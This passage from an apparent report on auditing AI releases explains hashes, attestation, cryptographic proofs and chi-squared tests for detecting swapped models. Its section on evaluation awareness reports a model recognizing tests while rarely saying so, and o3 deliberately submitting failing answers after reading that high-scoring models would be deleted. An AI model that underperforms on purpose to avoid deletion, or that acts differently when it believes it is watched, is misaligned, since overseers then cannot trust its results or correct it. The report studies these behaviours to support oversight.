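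Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to avoid this by proving that each step of an ordinary service stayed within permitted rounding limits. The main demonstration so far used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and a proof took 450 seconds. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a method that needs less computation, in which the server commits to all its intermediate values but reveals only those along a path through the network. Checking takes 12 milliseconds, but most of the calculation is not checked.

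### Comparing answers

Outsiders can look for a swapped model without the company's help by asking it the same questions many times and checking for patterns in the answers. For example, a model asked for a random number tends to give some numbers more often than others, and those numbers differ between models.

Suppose that a model asked for a number from 1 to 10 chooses 7 in 40% of its replies, as a very large set of reference answers has established. A service that claims to offer this model gives 50 replies, of which 31 are 7. The genuine model would average 20 sevens and 30 other numbers. Pearson's chi-squared statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count:

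(31 − 20)²/20 + (19 − 30)²/30 = 6.05 + 4.03 = 10.08

If the service were running the model it is claimed to run, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 10.08 only about 0.15% of the time, so the service is probably running something else.

The number of queries needed depends on how different the two models are. The figures in the table are for a tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of detecting a swap.

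| How often the substitute says 7 (genuine model: 40%) | Queries needed |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | about 63 |
| 45% | about 1,020 |
| 41% | about 25,300 |

Halving the difference in rates roughly quadruples the number of queries needed, so a dishonest service is harder to catch if it swaps the model only some of the time. If it sends a fifth of requests to the substitute that outputs 7 in 60% of replies, the overall rate is 44%, and the tester needs about 1,590 queries instead of 63.

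In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used this approach to check companies that resell access to other developers' models. They asked five multiple-choice questions 50 times each and combined the results. They tried every pairing of 16 models, 240 in all, and on average even the hardest pair to tell apart looked clearly different from an honest service. For the four models they studied most closely, the test gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. An audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

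Cai and colleagues had much less success with quantized copies of the same model. Programs trained to tell the copies' writing from the original's were right about half the time, no better than chance. A statistical comparison of whole answers also failed when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized copy. The probabilities that a model assigns to each token are more revealing, but in March 2025 Anthropic didn't share them with customers and OpenAI shared only the top 20. A dishonest service could also recognize well-known test questions and send them to the genuine model.

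A positive result doesn't show what changed, either. Miao and colleagues found that for some models a small change to the settings could trigger an alarm. Someone who tested 100 honest services at the 5% significance level would also expect about five false alarms, so a second test should come before any accusation.

The main weakness of this method for checking release promises is its reference. Miao and colleagues mostly compared resellers with the developer's own service, so if the developer itself has changed the model, both sides of the comparison change together. Outside testers with early access could solve this by collecting 5,000 reference answers while testing the model and asking the same questions after launch. Collecting that many answers cost Miao and colleagues under a dollar for each of the four models. The testers might have to allow for new filters or a new system prompt,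 but a difference would at least give them a reason to ask the developer what it had changed.

### When the same model behaves differently

Even if the released model is identical to the one tested, it may behave differently in use, because its inputs will differ from the test inputs and models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Its output mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Testers who relied on such mentions would therefore have missed most cases in which the model recognized a test. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test with a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers but then submitted answers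 that earned a failing score.

When a model recognizes a test, the result doesn't always change. GPT-5.5 often suspected that it was being tested and still answered correctly. But when a model does behave differently, hashes and proofs can't detect it, because the weights are the same during testing and after release. O'Brien recommends giving outside testers access to a model's internal workings, keeping its written reasoning readable, and monitoring it after release.

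The technical checks don't measure the quality of the test either. An enclave will certify a low score on a biology test even if the test made failing too easy or gave the model too little time. It also can't show whether the company rehearsed on the same questions outside the enclave, or whether the right people saw the score before approving the release.

### What is ready to use

Hashes are routine for software downloads, and developers could add them to system cards immediately. Anyone with an account and a trusted set of reference answers can already run a statistical test. Hardware attestation is commercially available, and Apple uses a version of it for the servers that handle some of its AI features. Attested safety audits have so far been prototyped only on a small model. Research software can produce cryptographic proofs for open models, but no leading developer appears to attach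 them to its products' answers.

The most useful first step would be to agree on what counts as the same model. A developer could publish a dated list with separate hashes for the weights, system prompt, filters and serving software. The system card, the outside testers' reports and the internal approval could all cite that list. An approval would then apply to one exact version, and an auditor inside the company could check which version was running.

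Cai and colleagues think the main barrier to attestation is whether developers are willing to take part. Customers could require attestation in their contracts, much as Arena requires matching versions as a condition of listing. Developers would reasonably object that they change their products too often to repeat every test, so each entry in the list could state which tests the developer had repeated and which results it was carrying over from an older version. A company that changed its system prompt every week could add 52 such entries a year.
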